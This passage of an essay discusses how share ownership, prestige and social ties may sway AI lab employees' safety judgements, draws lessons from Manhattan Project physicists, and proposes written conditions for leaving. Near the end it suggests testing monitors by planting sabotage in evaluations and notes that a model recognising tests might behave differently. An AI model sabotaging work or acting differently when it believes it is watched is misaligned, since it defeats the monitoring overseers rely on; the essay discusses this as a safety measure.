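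The listing could weaken that hold or prolong it. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings as soon as trading began. Someone with $10 million in shares could sell $1 million worth, enough to live on for years while working for a charity or a government. But she would still have $9 million in the company. If she successfully argued for a long pause and the share price fell by a third, she would lose $3 million.

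People who plan to give their money away have the same problem, though it is less obvious. An Anthropic employee explained in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that the company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. An early employee with $10 million in shares could therefore direct $20 million to charity by pledging half of them. A fall in the share price would shrink that gift, so she could feel generous while hoping that nothing slows the company down. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that philanthropies were preparing for a possible influx of money from AI companies' staff. If safety organisations come to rely on such gifts, the people who are supposed to check the companies will have the same conflict of interest.

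Shares may not be the worst influence on an employee's judgement. The same Anthropic employee thought that the value of his shares hardly affected his judgement, and that his social circle, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge affected it much more. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so his not noticing an effect from the shares was weak evidence that the effect was small. Both may be right. An employee can also sell shares to remove their influence, but prestige is harder to give up. Fortune (2026) reports that some job candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching to get through a highly competitive hiring process. People who have worked that hard to get in will find it difficult to conclude that they shouldn't be there.

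Todd finds it suspiciously convenient when someone concludes that their most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He recommends having close friends who are willing to challenge them, since most people go along with what a friend has decided. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company.

Companies could reduce the conflict by paying safety staff in cash, but Carlsmith notes that if staff gave up their shares without compensation, safety jobs would attract fewer of the researchers who also care about money. Another commenter saw a small advantage in owning shares, because an employee who asks colleagues to accept a costly delay is more persuasive if she will lose money too. That is a reason for her to own some shares, but not to hold most of her family's wealth in them.

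### The physicists who stayed

80,000 Hours posted the first version of its advice on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. A reader asked whether anyone should have worked on the first atomic bomb, except to shut the project down, if the physicist Hans Bethe had calculated a 10 per cent chance that it would set the atmosphere on fire. A member of 80,000 Hours answered that working on the actual bomb project would probably have been harmful, but that AI is different because a careful developer could greatly reduce the risk.

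Physicists considered in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe found it practically impossible. Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, later said he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million, according to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. He may have remembered a firmer rule than anyone had at the time. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI is more than 30,000 times that threshold.

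Most of the physicists joined because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb, a reason that AI researchers will recognise. German chemists had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who shared this fear, drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool whose wife was trapped in Poland, disliked using science to make such a weapon. But he concluded that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, and moved to the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, early in 1944.

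In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. When Joseph Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project because his reason for being there was gone. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, a charge he refuted. The authorities let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, and he left on Christmas Eve. He is generally thought to be the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. His departure didn't noticeably slow the work, and because he couldn't explain his reasons, he couldn't persuade anyone else to leave.

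Rotblat's *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) describes why the other scientists stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to postpone the debate about its use until after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once the German threat was gone, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, said decades later that he wished he had walked away when Germany surrendered in May 1945, but that the idea had not occurred to him at the time.

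Szilard stayed on the project and protested. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard sent the petition through official channels so that the signatories would not break secrecy rules. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman never saw it. The army kept the petition secret for more than a decade.

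The petition failed because the signatories relied on their opponents to deliver it and waited until the bomb was almost ready. Scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. They founded an association and lobbied against a bill that would have left the army with great power over atomic energy. In 1946 Congress put the work under a civilian commission, but the scientists failed to stop the arms race with the Soviet Union.

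AI researchers are in a different position from the physicists in several ways. Germany's bomb programme turned out to be hardly a rival, while AI developers can see their competitors' products, so the fear that brought people into the field is unlikely to vanish in a single month. The physicists worked for a government in wartime secrecy, with no press coverage of their project and no shares in it to sell. They were also making something meant to kill, whereas AI models have many peaceful uses. On the other hand, somebody has to decide to drop a bomb, while an AI system might cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon, perhaps even during testing. Researchers who put off their moral questions until the system works may therefore not get the chance to ask them.

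The ease with which people continued after their original reason had gone does carry over to AI. Curiosity, loyalty and a new enemy took its place. An AI researcher who joined a company to keep a careless rival from winning may later stay, even after her own company becomes careless, to keep China from winning.

### Conditions to write down

Before she starts, a researcher can write down what would make her leave. Todd recommends making such commitments in writing, preferably to friends, because people's standards tend to slide. Each compromise is only slightly worse than the last, so she may never feel that it is time to resign.

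Writing down her expectations in advance also makes it harder for her to explain away evidence later. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that her company is careful. She thinks a careful company would have a 20 per cent chance of breaking a certain safety promise within two years, and a careless one an 80 per cent chance. If the company breaks the promise, her confidence should fall to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 37 per cent. If she has not recorded those chances, she can easily persuade herself afterwards that even a careful company would have had to break it.

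A useful condition for leaving describes something the researcher will be able to observe, includes a date or quantity where possible, and follows from one of her reasons for being in the job. These examples match the main arguments for staying.

| Reason for staying | Condition for leaving |
|---|---|
| My research makes the company's models safer | After 12 months, the company has not used any of it to train, test or monitor a model |
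| I work on safety, not capabilities | For three months, more than a quarter of my time has gone to making models more capable |
| We are more careful than our rivals | We weaken a safety commitment I have named, or fail for six months to match a rival's stronger one |
| Our rivals would carry on if we stopped | The main rivals accept a limit that outsiders can verify, and we refuse it |
| Safety work can keep up | We begin a larger training run after our evaluators report that they cannot adequately monitor the last model |
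| I can object from inside | Managers punish someone for raising a safety concern in good faith |

An employee who joined Anthropic because of its pledge to pause would have met the third condition in February 2026, when the company dropped the pledge. She might still have had good reasons to stay, but she would have had to tell somebody what they were.

A researcher may learn something that makes a condition on her list foolish. She could allow herself to change it only after explaining the change to two people outside the company, and keep the old condition in force for another three months. This stops her from abandoning a condition as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The list could also include steps short of leaving, such as refusing to work on a particular training run.

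A researcher will also need to be able to afford to leave. The 2023 version of 80,000 Hours' advice recommends enough savings to cover six to twelve months of expenses. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost their value. He has also named losing his freedom to write as one condition for leaving, but his essay does not list events that should make Anthropic itself drop out of the AI race.

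### Would Amodei's promise ever take effect?

Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely, and promised on behalf of his whole company that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This is a weak condition for leaving because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Outsiders cannot observe that, and the leaders have billions of dollars and most of their life's work at stake, which gives them reason not to change their minds. It also sets a very low standard for continuing. Someone can believe that safe AI is possible in principle while admitting that nobody knows how to build it, which is roughly Hubinger's position on superintelligence. Anthropic could keep that belief even if every safety method it tried had failed, because the next one might work.

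The promise does not define stopping either. The company might halt new training but keep selling its existing models or using them for research. Even if Amodei decided that nobody could build AI safely, his other reasons for building it would still seem to apply. He would still not want an authoritarian state to build it first, and he does not explain why he would stop despite that concern.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he made a stronger commitment. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes him as promising to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The November promise to stop lets Anthropic continue while it is unsure whether safe AI is possible, whereas this one commits it to wait until it is confident of safety. He also said the company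 would not bend to business or political pressure, but Anthropic still decides for itself how much confidence is enough.

Anthropic could turn either promise into a condition that others can check. For instance, its embedded evaluators could plant 1,000 acts of sabotage in realistic tests and publish how many the company's monitors catch. Anthropic could commit not to begin training a more capable model until the monitors have caught at least 990 and the evaluators have published that result. The numbers are only examples, and a model that recognised the tests might behave differently outside them. But if the monitors caught only 900 of the acts, employees, investors and rivals would know that the company had promised to wait.

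The delayed training run will provide an early test. Amodei has not said publicly how much progress on safety would convince him that it can begin in January. Before then, Anthropic's employees could each write down what they think the company should have achieved, and later compare their lists with the reasons it gives for its decision.
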